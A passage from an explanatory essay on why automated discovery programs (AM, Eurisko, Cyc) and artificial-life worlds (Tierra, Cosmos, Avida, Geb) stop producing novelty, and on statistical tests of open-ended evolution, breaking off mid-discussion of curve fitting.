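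CANONIZE could then find nothing new. It recognised only a few built-in ways of altering a list, such as reordering, adding, deleting or changing its members, and a row of identical Ts had too little structure for it to work on. A more general rule might have discovered modular arithmetic by grouping numbers by their remainder after division by 3, with 1 standing for 4, 7, 10 and so on. AM's version couldn't do this, and it made only the one discovery.

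AM also never recorded that (T, T, T) stood for all lists with three members. Lenat supplied that interpretation when he chose the name. Haase designed Cyrano to store classes of lists, such as all five-member lists, and to extend list operations to them. Joining a two-member list to a three-member list always gives a five-member list, so joining lists becomes addition.

The closure condition explains well why AM made one major advance, from sets to numbers, and never made another. It explains the falling hit rate less convincingly, because several of AM's other rules could still use their own results. It also fits Eurisko less well than AM, since in Haase's view Lenat had ended up designing Eurisko's more general heuristics around much the same requirement.

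Haase accepted that a program that meets the closure condition can still fill up with useless concepts, and in 1987 he had only tentative ideas about how to choose among them. The direct test would be to repair CANONIZE, leave the rest of AM unchanged and see how far the program got beyond numbers. Cyrano changed much more, and in 1987 it had not yet made enough progress to settle the question.

### Too little knowledge

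In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) gave a new explanation of why both programs stopped improving. They had expected the final limit to be computing time, and had hoped it would be the need for new representations. They now thought a program had to start with "a massive fraction of consensus reality", the everyday facts that almost everyone knows.

Lenat argued two years later that most learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows, often by analogy. Someone who knows about both medicine and war can ask whether there is a military equivalent of vaccination, but a program that knows only about fleets can't. He estimated that Eurisko knew about 10,000 things and a six-year-old child about a billion. If he was right, Eurisko had very little at its fringe to learn and soon ran out, and a better language for heuristics could have helped only to a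 limited extent.

Some of Eurisko's results fit this view. The program tried to build models of its users but learned very little, which Lenat already blamed in 1983 on its lack of any deep model of how people use computers. Its greatest success, in Traveller, fits less well. Lenat had written that Eurisko's lack of common sense left it with few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. Ignorance might help a program find loopholes in a small artificial world but hurt it elsewhere. But Eurisko also ran out of things to try in Traveller, and it isn't obvious that everyday facts would have given it more to try.

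Lenat acted on the knowledge explanation for the rest of his career. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a form a computer could use. He planned to "prime the pump" with enough facts for the program to learn the rest mostly by itself, largely by reading. Cyc had about half a million entries in 1989. Lenat expected that number to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994, when he thought Cyc would reach the crossover point. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title was "September 1, 1994", ten years after the project began.

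The date passed, and Lenat (1995) was still making the same argument for priming the pump. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, reports that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came, and Liu considers the project a failure. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is kinder and calls it a ground-breaking experiment "that never fully gelled".

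Cyc's history is strong evidence against Lenat's forecast, but weaker evidence against his explanation of Eurisko. Thirty million hand-written assertions may still have been too few, or the wrong kind of knowledge. Cyc was also a different program. White_Flame says Lenat originally intended it to be a knowledge assistant for Eurisko's discovery engine. Running Eurisko with and without Cyc would have tested his explanation directly, but Lenat does not appear to have published that comparison.

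The evaluator can also contain too little knowledge. Lenat warned in 1983 that a discovery program can't get beyond the knowledge built into its simulator. If the simulator used Newton's physics, the program might rediscover Newton's laws, or Lagrange's later reformulation of them, but it would never discover Einstein's, even with more running time or better heuristics.

This would explain why the Traveller agenda ran out of tasks, since a fixed set of rules contains a limited number of loopholes. When the organisers changed the rules for the 1982 tournament, Eurisko found a new winning fleet with the help of heuristics it already had, as one would expect if the old rules had been the limit. But Lenat doesn't say whether the search had already stalled under the 1981 rules, so the new fleet may only show that Eurisko could adapt.

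### Critics who doubted that anyone knew

While Lenat was revising his explanations, other researchers were asking whether anyone outside the project could judge them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as an example of a wider problem in which AI researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Their complaint affects every explanation of the plateau, because it is hard to say why a method stopped working if its published description is incomplete.

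Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They argued for the representation account, including the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. Lenat agreed with the critics that better reporting was needed and accepted many of their detailed points, such as that AM's 243 published heuristics corresponded to only about 150 separate pieces of code, some of them very large.

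While writing the reply, Lenat and his co-author also noticed that AM's code contained a good deal of unacknowledged knowledge about elementary mathematics. Its heuristics relied on conditions such as "not often" and "similar to", which Lenat had coded in simple ways that happened to suit the subject. AM may have stalled when it reached concepts that these simple versions no longer suited, which makes the representation and knowledge explanations harder to tell apart.

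Haase was more sympathetic to Lenat. He suggested that the dispute might be one of theorists criticising an experimentalist, and he praised Lenat for going back to a failed program to find out what had gone wrong, which few AI researchers did. But in *Lenat's AM program* (1987), a post to an online AI discussion list, Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, objected that nobody had rigorously tested any of Lenat's three successive explanations with controlled experiments. More than ten years after AM, he wrote, researchers still did not understand why it had worked.

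Dietterich proposed a rival hypothesis, that AM's operations for creating concepts happened to generate a space full of interesting mathematics. If so, the heuristics saved some time but weren't essential, and a brute-force search would have worked with a manageable amount of extra computation. The Lisp representation didn't matter either, because AM very rarely used the operations that edited it. General knowledge of the world could hardly have been necessary, because AM succeeded without it.

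His best evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, who developed a set of operators and applied them by brute force. The search rediscovered many of AM's concepts, including addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms, without editing the internal code of the starting concepts. This shows that a search can reach these ideas without AM's heuristics or its Lisp edits, but not that AM reached them that way. Shen also knew what AM had found when he designed his operators, so he may have built some of that knowledge into them.

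Dietterich was mainly explaining AM's success, but his hypothesis could also explain the plateau. Interesting concepts might be common near elementary set theory and rare further out. If so, a brute-force search from the same starting point should slow down at about the same place.

Dietterich and Lenat also disagreed about how often AM mutated Lisp definitions. Lenat wrote that AM typically worked by modifying and combining them, while Dietterich said that it hardly ever mutated them. Now that White_Flame has found AM's code, someone could run it and count the mutations.

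Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer who has long argued that a self-improving AI could very quickly become vastly more capable, gave another explanation in 2008. He thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, because it could change even the heuristics it used to change other heuristics. He argued that it stalled because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search and go to the promising parts. Eurisko changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules, so its changes led to too few further improvements.

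Yudkowsky's explanation fits the record. Eurisko spent much of its time on trivial variants, and Lenat had to prune its heuristics. But Yudkowsky gave no way to measure insight apart from the success of the search. Without one, his explanation amounts to little more than the claim that Eurisko stalled because it was bad at finding improvements. Someone could test it by replacing Eurisko's source of new heuristics with a better one while keeping its language, starting facts and evaluator the same.

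Yudkowsky also thought Lenat had wasted his later career on Cyc. They agreed that Eurisko lacked some kind of knowledge, but Lenat wanted to supply it as millions of facts, while Yudkowsky thought an AI had to be able to generate such facts itself.

No controlled test has separated these explanations. Such a test would start with several copies of a stalled Eurisko and change one thing in each: its slots, its rules for forming concepts, its stock of facts, its simulator or its source of new heuristics. Lenat was trying to make one program work, and over six years he changed several of these together.

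## Tierra and evolution without a set goal, from 1990

Eurisko relied on scores and on Lenat's judgement. Around 1990 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), a system with no scores. It is a simulated computer whose programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for room in its memory. Programs persist only if they leave copies.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992), Ray argued that selection by a programmer's criteria "can never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms in such a system can't invent their own fitness functions (the evolutionary term for evaluators). He hoped Tierra would eventually produce something like the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared within a short period more than 500 million years ago.

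### How Tierra works

The programs, which Ray called creatures, share a memory, the "soup", that holds about 60,000 instructions. Each creature is a sequence of machine instructions in one block of the soup, with its own simulated processor to run them. Ray treated processor time as the creatures' energy and memory as their living space.

A routine called the slicer gives each creature a short turn on the processor. If every turn is the same length, short creatures have an advantage because they have less to copy. If turns are proportional to a creature's length, size alone gives no advantage.

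When the soup is 80% full, another routine, the reaper, starts killing creatures from the top of a queue. New creatures join at the bottom. A creature moves up when one of its instructions fails, and down when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. Badly broken programs therefore die early, and the risk of death generally rises with age.

Tierra flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. It flips bits more often during copying, about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally go slightly wrong, such as by adding two instead of one.

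In an ordinary machine language, almost any random change breaks a program. Lenat had the same trouble with large blocks of Lisp. Ray addressed it with a language of only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. Ordinary programs use numbers to specify where in memory to go next, so a small error sends them to the wrong place. A Tierran jump instruction is instead followed by a short pattern, or template, such as 0001, and the processor goes to the nearest place with the opposite pattern, 1110. Ray took the idea from biology, where molecules with matching shapes bind to each other.

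Tierra's creatures copy themselves, so a mutation can change how a creature makes offspring as well as the creature itself. Some creatures came to copy so sloppily that they moved pieces of code between genomes, and evolution could then continue with mutation switched off. In this limited sense, Tierra's variation operators also evolved.

### Parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Ray started each run with one hand-written creature, 80 instructions long, which he had written to debug the system. This ancestor finds the templates that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of that size, copies itself into it one instruction at a time, releases the copy as an independent creature, and starts on the next. The first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 creatures fill the soup and the reaper starts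 killing creatures.

In the run that Ray described most fully, the next important creature arose from a measurement error. A single flipped bit can turn the template that marks the copying routine into the one that marks the end of the creature. A creature with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring get only the first 45 instructions and lack the copying routine.

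A 45-instruction creature has no copying routine, so it can't reproduce alone. Creatures can write only to their own memory, but they can read and run code anywhere nearby. When the short creature searches for a copying routine, it finds the matching template in a neighbour, and the neighbour's code makes the copy. This parasite can outbreed its host because it has less to copy. If hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover.

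Over about a billion executed instructions, an arms race followed:

- **79 instructions:** hosts that resisted the parasites. Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of these hosts, and it reproduced a little and then died out.
- **51 instructions:** parasites that got round the resistance. They descended directly from the 45-instruction type.
- **80 instructions:** hyper-parasites, which differed from the ancestor in 19 places. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine loaded the hyper-parasite's own location and length into the parasite's processor. From then on the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.
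- **61 instructions:** "social" creatures, which could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Each relied on a template in its neighbour's tail to get back to its own beginning, which let it manage with less code.
- **27 instructions:** cheaters that sat between social creatures and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

Ray designed none of these strategies. The strategies also affected which other creatures could survive. In one experiment, with mutation off, Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together, and only the eight shortest survived 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's.

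### What happened in longer runs

When every creature got the same amount of processor time, evolution made the programs shorter. Ray repeated one such run several times, changing only the random numbers. The programs stopped shrinking at 22 instructions in some runs and at 27 or 30 in others, even when he let the runs continue for much longer. The 22-instruction creature copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor.

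A run of fifteen billion instructions produced a more surprising improvement. A 36-instruction creature had evolved three copies of the working part of its copying loop, so it spent fewer steps checking whether it had finished. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. The creature had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time.

Ray also tried favouring large creatures. Their length usually increased steadily and then levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run it kept increasing, apparently without limit, and passed 23,000.

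He studied most closely the long runs with a size-neutral slicer, the longest of which lasted 2.86 billion executed instructions. Creatures stayed at 80-odd instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Creatures 400 to 800 instructions long then took over within one or two million executed instructions. Afterward, long quiet periods alternated with chaotic ones in which creatures often failed to produce offspring of their own length, but the population never settled at much larger or smaller sizes.

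New lengths kept appearing. One run of 526 million instructions produced 366 different lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. The second run was nearly five times as long but produced only about three times as many lengths, which suggests a slowdown, though two runs are weak evidence. A new length also may not mean new behaviour. Russell Standish, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, began to separate the two in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* (1999). He took about 830 creatures from a day-long run and found only 103 distinct kinds of behaviour among them. He also noted that Tierra produces most of its diversity early in a run.

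### Longer creatures, but no more complex

A long program can be mostly junk, so Standish needed a measure that ignored instructions with no effect. Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, defined a creature's complexity by how many other programs would behave in the same way. With complexity measured in instructions, the formula is:

*C* = *ℓ* − log₃₂ *ω*

Here *ℓ* is a program length long enough to contain the creature, and *ω* is the number of programs of that length that behave the same way as the creature. The logarithm has base 32 because Tierra has 32 instructions. If a creature is 80 instructions long, but 20 of its positions could hold any instruction without changing what it does, then 32²⁰ programs behave the same way, and its complexity is 80 − 20 = 60.

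To decide whether two creatures behaved identically, Standish paired each one in the soup with every other creature from the run and compared the outcomes. This left 26 distinct types. He then changed one or two instructions at a time in each type to estimate how many variants would behave the same, sampling at random when there were too many to test. The calculation took almost eight years of processor time, spread over many machines.

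The run lasted six billion instructions, with a slicer that was neutral about size. Creatures grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion, but their complexity did not increase. These are some of the types he measured:

| First appeared (millions of instructions) | Length | Estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ancestor) | 80 | 70.0 |
| 2 (the parasite) | 45 | 36.8 |
| 55 | 150 | 62.9 |
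| 359 | 236 | 63.8 |
| 2,461 | 194 | 42.8 |
| 3,321 | 397 | 34.3 |
| 5,104 | 38 | 26.2 |

The hand-written ancestor had the highest complexity of all 26 types. The 397-instruction creature was nearly five times as long, but more than 360 of its instructions were, in effect, padding. Seventeen of the types appeared in the first 402 million instructions, and none appeared in the next two billion. The nine that appeared after that were all much less complex than the ancestor.

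The measure counts behaviour between pairs of creatures, so it can miss relationships that need three. It also measures only the complexity of individual creatures. Standish later pointed out that on Earth the complexity of whole ecosystems has risen more clearly than that of individual organisms. Tierra's parasites and hosts might have formed a more complex community while each creature stayed simple, but he had no good way to measure that.

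Standish's follow-up, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, tested two possible causes of the plateau. One was the slicer's preference for short creatures, which he varied from mild to none in runs of up to ten billion instructions. With no preference, creatures grew until one took up more than half the soup and had no room to reproduce, which ended the run. A very slight preference gave the best results. In one run, a creature with nearly twice the ancestor's complexity appeared within 50 million instructions. Another exceeded the ancestor's complexity at about 4.1 billion instructions, and only simple creatures appeared after that.

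The other possible cause was that Tierra's random numbers came from an algorithm. An algorithm can't create information, so Standish reasoned that the complexity of the whole system could never exceed what it started with. He replaced the algorithm with a generator that drew on unpredictable events in the computer's hardware. Neither change produced open-ended growth. The highest complexity came from a run with the new generator, but he thought the overall difference was unlikely to be statistically significant.

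### Taylor's case against the environment

Tim Taylor built Cosmos, a system similar to Tierra, for his doctorate at Edinburgh. Its programs lived on a grid and had to collect energy to keep running. In *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, Taylor (1999) found that the programs improved mainly by dropping unnecessary instructions and adding instructions for collecting energy. Both improvements had limits, because a program has only so many unnecessary instructions to drop, and programs that collected too much energy starved their neighbours, after which evolution more or less stopped. Taylor saw little sign of any other kind of improvement.

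Cosmos never produced parasites. Its programs normally couldn't read each other's code, so Taylor ran nine experiments in which they could, but still none appeared. A single flipped bit turns Tierra's ancestor into a working parasite, but no single mutation could do this in Cosmos. Taylor concluded that Tierra's parasites depended on particular details of its design. The test was flawed because the code-reading mechanism also made programs copy themselves much less accurately, and most of the runs soon degenerated. It still shows that Tierra's ecology was a less general result than it seemed.

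Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, followed Ray in dividing Tierra's innovations into ecological solutions, such as parasites, and optimisations, such as the unrolled loop. He thought systems like Tierra could produce mostly "more-of-the-same", such as even tighter code, because the designer had fixed what creatures were and how they could affect one another. A creature could run its neighbour's code but couldn't damage or eat it. Making instructions used up no resources, so a creature would have gained nothing by eating another. The processor that interpreted a creature's code lay outside the soup, where evolution couldn't alter it.

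Living things have far more freedom. They can evolve to use light, sound or electricity that their ancestors ignored, and single cells can evolve into bodies. Taylor admitted that it was hard to define what counts as fundamentally new, and he hadn't built a world with fewer restrictions to see whether innovation continued there. His argument explains why the same few kinds of innovation kept turning up, but it doesn't show that removing the restrictions would be enough for new kinds to keep appearing.

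Ray had already tried a richer environment. Ray (1997), in *Network Tierra*, wrote that the original Tierra had shown "only modest increases in complexity". The new version ran on networked computers in several countries, using their spare processor time. When someone touched the keyboard, Tierra paused on that machine, and creatures that tried to move there died. Ray (1998) reported that over 48 hours on 148 machines, 37% of speed readings were zero. A creature that could sense conditions across the network and choose a good machine should therefore have had an advantage.

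Ray wrote an ancestor in which one part copied the program while another compared machines and chose where to send the offspring. In tests between November 1996 and January 1997, evolution simplified the sensing part and then removed it. The programs that took over sent their offspring to machines more or less at random. Similarly, Taylor started nine runs of Cosmos with programs that reproduced sexually, and the programs lost that ability in all nine.

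The network experiments may not have tested the ancestor fairly. In October 1997 Ray's team found bugs that had kept creatures from sensing about 90% of the network, so their sensing code may have been nearly useless. According to Standish, the team later got creatures to keep their specialised parts despite mutation, but never got the growth in complexity it wanted.

### Did Tierra have a hidden evaluator?

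Tierra had no fixed score and still plateaued, so removing the score is not enough to keep a search going. Those who blame plateaus on fixed evaluators can reply that Tierra effectively had one, because every creature had to do the same job, copying itself, on the same machine with the same slicer and reaper. Ray partly agreed, writing that Tierra's uniform physical environment had an "implicit fitness function" that favoured copying with less processor time.

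Biologists have seen a similar effect in test tubes. When a viral enzyme copies strands of RNA repeatedly, the strands evolve into a small molecule, about 200 units long, that the enzyme copies especially fast. Taylor quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who observed that evolution then stops at this "stable and rather simple end point".

A hidden evaluator explains why Tierra's creatures became so short when short creatures had the advantage, but not why some runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions. A 22-instruction creature was possible under the same rules and would have copied itself faster, so it would have scored higher under the supposed evaluator. Ray thought these runs were stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. This is a limit of the representation, and Ray's tests of the language also point to representation. Of the four instruction sets he compared,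 two evolved a great deal and two hardly evolved.

The arms race is also hard to describe as a search against a fixed evaluator, which would score a creature the same regardless of its neighbours. Copying always decided survival, but what a creature needed to survive changed with the population around it. The 45-instruction parasite coexisted with the ancestor indefinitely but died out among the 79-instruction hosts, and the hyper-parasites' trick was useful only while there were parasites to exploit.

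Hall's point that biological evolution never stalled applies here too, since that rule and the laws of physics are just as fixed in nature. The hidden-evaluator reply is more convincing if it means that Tierra's physics gave creatures too few ways to survive and reproduce, but then it is much the same as Taylor's argument.

Changing how Tierra shares out processor time provides a partial test. Creatures shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions when each got equal time, and grew to several hundred when time was proportional to length. With a rule between these two, Standish briefly got more complex creatures. Each rule changed where evolution settled, but none kept complexity rising. These experiments changed nothing else about Tierra, though, and left creatures with nothing to do except copy themselves and exploit each other.

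Scale could also be part of the explanation. Ray's soup held only a few hundred creatures of the ancestor's size, and Standish's was about twice as big. Neither tested whether a world thousands of times larger would have kept producing new kinds of creature. Avida, a successor to Tierra, then provided a more direct test of the environment by giving creatures other tasks and rewarding them with processor time.

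## Avida and how to tell a slowing search from a stopped one

Avida's programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space as Tierra's do, but can also earn extra processor time by solving logic problems. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created the system at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami calls Tierra a "proof of concept" and says he wanted something he could experiment on, as the biologist Richard Lenski does with *E. coli*.

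Researchers choose the tasks and rewards in Avida, so it has an explicit evaluator, which Ray had wanted to avoid. But this also lets them change the evaluator without changing anything else.

### How the programs earn processor time

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a grid with room for 3,600 programs. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. When a program copies itself, the offspring replaces whatever was in a random cell next to the parent or in the parent's own cell. About one copied instruction in 400 is miscopied, and copying sometimes adds or drops an instruction.

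The programs read in strings of 32 ones and zeros, and the tasks are logical operations on one or two of these strings. The language has only one such operation built in, NAND, which gives 0 where both strings have a 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. For the short strings 1100 and 1010, the result is 0111. Programs have to build the other operations out of NANDs. Each task multiplies a program's processor speed, and harder tasks multiply it by more:

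| Tasks | Fewest NANDs needed | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, A OR NOT B | 2 | 4 |
| OR, A AND NOT B | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", gives 1 where the two strings match and 0 where they differ. For 1100 and 1010 the answer is 1001, and one way to get it is:

1. 1100 NAND 1010 = 0111
2. 1100 NAND 0111 = 1011
3. 1010 NAND 0111 = 1101
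4. 1011 NAND 1101 = 0110
5. 0110 NAND 0110 = 1001

These lines include several of the easier tasks. The first line is NAND, the first four together make XOR, and the fifth is NOT. A program that can already do XOR and NOT therefore has most of what it needs for EQU, but it still has to coordinate these steps with instructions for input, storage and output. The shortest EQU program that Lenski's team could write had 19 instructions.

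Each task speeds up a program only once in its life, so the list limits the total speedup. A program that does all nine tasks reaches that limit, running 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as fast as a program of the same length that does none.

### Rewards for the easier tasks

Lenski's team started 50 populations with a program that could copy itself but could not do any of the tasks. They let each population run for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations, and 23 of the 50 evolved EQU. They then repeated the experiment with different rewards:

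| Tasks rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the easier tasks | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations with no reward for easier tasks failed even though they tested more programs. Their programs were shorter and reproduced faster, so each population tested an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine tasks were rewarded. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and nothing guided these populations towards the few that perform EQU.

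No single easier task was essential for evolving EQU. The middle row covers all 36 ways of withholding one or two rewards, with ten populations for each, and EQU evolved at least once in every case. The drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance.

This kind of experiment is missing for Eurisko. Only the evaluator changed, while the language, mutation rate and world size stayed the same. A search can evidently stall because its evaluator gives no credit for partial progress, even when the language can express the answer and small changes can reach it. The experiment shows only that the EQU-only populations were much slower, not that they would never have succeeded.

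Sixteen mutations would have been enough to turn the ancestor into a program that did EQU, but the lines of descent in the successful populations took between 51 and 721 steps. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the step just before EQU was a mutation that broke NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome. One of their offspring gained EQU through a further mutation, but lost it when the researchers reversed the harmful one. Three of the 23 populations depended on a harmful step like this. A search that kept only improvements would have rejected all three steps, much as the sorting search discarded AB, AC.

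That population also reached the ceiling. The researchers traced a line of descent of 344 steps, and from step 306 onwards its programs did all nine tasks. No new tasks appeared after that because the evaluator had no others to reward, so the programs could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently.

### Counting what lasts

Researchers can easily count new abilities when they have listed them in advance. Tierra and most other artificial worlds have no such list, so researchers needed another way to measure novelty. Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, and Norman Packard proposed measuring how long each innovation lasts, since useful ones should persist long after useless ones have disappeared.

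Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, start by choosing a component to track, such as a genotype (one exact version of a program) or a family of animals. They then define:

- **activity**: the number of time steps for which a component has existed so far, which drops to zero if it dies out
- **diversity**: the number of components present
- **mean cumulative activity**: the total activity of all the components present, divided by diversity
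- **new activity**: the total activity of the components that have only just lasted long enough to look useful, divided by diversity

To decide how long a component must last to count, the researchers run a neutral shadow alongside the real system. Each birth or death in the real run is matched by one in the shadow, but there the parent or victim is chosen at random, so components can last only by luck.

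Suppose four genotypes are present at step 10, with ages of 10, 6, 4 and 1. Diversity is 4, total activity is 21 and mean activity is 21 ÷ 4 = 5.25. If genotypes in the shadow hardly ever last more than three steps, the researchers might count genotypes aged 4 or 5 as new. Only one qualifies, so new activity is its age divided by diversity, or 4 ÷ 4 = 1. If the shadow's mean activity is 1.6, the mean activity due to selection is 5.25 − 1.6 = 3.65.

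Now suppose the same four genotypes, and no others, are present at step 20. New activity has fallen to zero. Mean activity has risen to 15.25 even though nothing new has been invented, so it is a poor measure of progress on its own.

Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
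| 2. Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3. Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

In class 3, useful innovations keep arriving and the number of components that coexist keeps growing.

Their appendix defines a quantity as "unbounded" only if it grows at least in proportion to time. A diversity equal to the square root of the number of steps would reach 1,000 after a million steps and 10,000 after a hundred million, and would never stop growing. It would still count as bounded, so by this definition class 2 includes systems that are only slowing down.

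They applied the test to Echo, a world by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo fell into class 1 or 2 across a wide range of settings. They also applied it to two fossil databases, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity kept rising over more than 500 million years, which put life on Earth in class 3. A 1997 comparison by Bedau's group had given a similar result for two other artificial worlds, Evita and Bugs. The 1998 paper concludes that probably no existing artificial system was in class 3.

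Echo and the fossil record aren't directly comparable, although the contrast between them fits the general impression that artificial worlds run out of novelty. Bedau and colleagues counted genotypes in Echo but whole families in the fossil record. They had no shadow run for the fossils and assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted. There is also less ancient rock to search than recent rock, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. Echo had a single site with at most a few hundred agents in the runs they plotted, so we can't tell from the result whether the cause was a flaw in its design or a lack of scale.

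### Geb passes the test

*Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reported that Geb was the first artificial system to reach class 3. Geb is a grid of 400 squares, each with room for one agent. Every agent has a small neural network, which grows according to rules in its genes and lets it turn, move, mate and kill. Geb has no score or list of tasks. Whether an agent survives depends only on what other agents do.

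Channon tracked the rules that agents used to grow their networks. In a typical run of six million time steps, with over 580 million births, new activity stayed positive and mean activity kept climbing. Diversity stayed bounded because such small networks and populations can hold only a limited number of rules. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that a rising mean could also make total activity unbounded, though they had never seen it happen. Channon added this case as a second form of class 3, and 17 of his 20 runs qualified.

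Channon then looked for faults in the test and found two. First, the shadow drifts. It starts out identical to the real population, but after millions of random births and deaths the two have little in common, so the comparison is no longer fair. Second, a single component can inflate the mean. If one rule has lasted 1,000 steps and three others have lasted 2, 3 and 4, the mean is about 252, while the median is 3.5. When Channon switched to the median and subtracted the shadow's, Geb's growth appeared to be bounded. He didn't trust this result either, because it relied on the same drifting shadow.

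Channon repaired both faults in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). He reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. At each check, a component gained a point if it had survived only in Geb and lost one if it had survived only in the shadow. He also required the median to keep growing. Geb still passed in 15 of 20 runs. In three of the others the population almost died out, and in two the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed these failures on the world's small size.

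Stout and Spector tried to build simple, unlifelike systems that would pass the repaired test, and failed, which suggests the test is hard to fool. But Channon could describe only Geb's early species. At first, agents spun in circles while fighting and mating. Then "rebels" appeared that turned to face the spinners and attacked them. After that the networks became too complicated to understand, and he said that identifying new behaviours as they appeared was impossible in practice. The statistics indicate that Geb keeps producing useful new rules, but nobody can say what the rules do. They might be the kind of novelty that Banzhaf said would need a new model, or endless small adjustments to spinning and attacking.

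Bedau and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. The researcher has to choose the components before measuring anything, so the statistics can't directly register a new kind of component.

### Measuring degrees of open-endedness

By 2019 some researchers had lost interest in pass-or-fail tests of open-endedness. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues argue that it is a matter of degree and that no artificial system is close to being fully open-ended. They also found that Channon's test still has a gap. If just over half of the components are old ones that selection preserves unchanged, even the median will keep rising.

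MODES stands for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems. It replaces the shadow with a simpler filter, which counts a component only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. Four measures then apply to the components that pass:

- **Change** is the number that were not there at the previous check.
- **Novelty** is the number that have never been there at any earlier check.
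- **Complexity** is the largest number of instructions that matter in any one program. The researchers replace each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and count it if fitness falls.
- **Ecology** measures how many types coexist and how evenly. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each type's share of the total. Two equally common types score 1, four score 2, and a single type scores 0.

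If a population switches from type X to type Y and back to X, the return to X scores 1 for change but 0 for novelty. Measuring the two separately also fits the earlier distinction between a score that stops rising and new kinds that stop appearing.

Dolson and colleagues first tried the measures on a simple test problem with strings of 20 bits. Complexity rose to 20 and stopped, and in the standard set-up novelty fell to zero in all but one run. They then ran Avida with the nine logic tasks and again without any tasks, a set-up much like Tierra. Without tasks, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, because simpler programs copy themselves faster. With tasks, complexity was still rising when the runs ended.

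This is good evidence for Taylor's view that Tierra's creatures stayed simple because their world gave them so little to do. Population size mattered less, at least within the narrow range tested. Increasing it from 500 programs to 2,000 made no clear difference to the amount of change when there were no tasks, and only a slight difference when there were. Even with tasks, novelty gradually declined. A list of nine tasks can delay a plateau in complexity, but it probably can't prevent one.

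In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied Channon's repaired test to another artificial world, the Tree of Life Simulation, which Sinapayen created. Its agents eat one another, clone themselves and branch into what look like species. They ran the simulation 20 times, for two million steps each. Before they subtracted the shadow, total activity seemed unbounded in 8 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. After they subtracted it, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was zero nearly all the time.

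Eight runs that seemed open-ended on the simplest measure did no better than chance on the stricter measures, which shows how much the shadow matters. The study is less conclusive about the simulation. The components were single inherited values, such as a speed of 3, and de Pinho and Sinapayen think counting whole agents or species might give a different answer. They also classified the curves by eye and say a more systematic method would be better.

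### The boundedness illusion

Dolson and colleagues warned against judging plateaus by eye. They recommended fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best one has an upper limit. Some of these researchers had already found that this method can also go wrong.

Wiser, Dolson and colleagues, in *The Boundedness Illusion* (2018), compared the two kinds of curve that Lenski's group had used for bacteria:

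- the hyperbola, *w* = 1 + *at*/(*t* + *b*), with a ceiling of 1 + *a*
- the power law, *w* = (*bt* + 1)^*a*, with no ceiling

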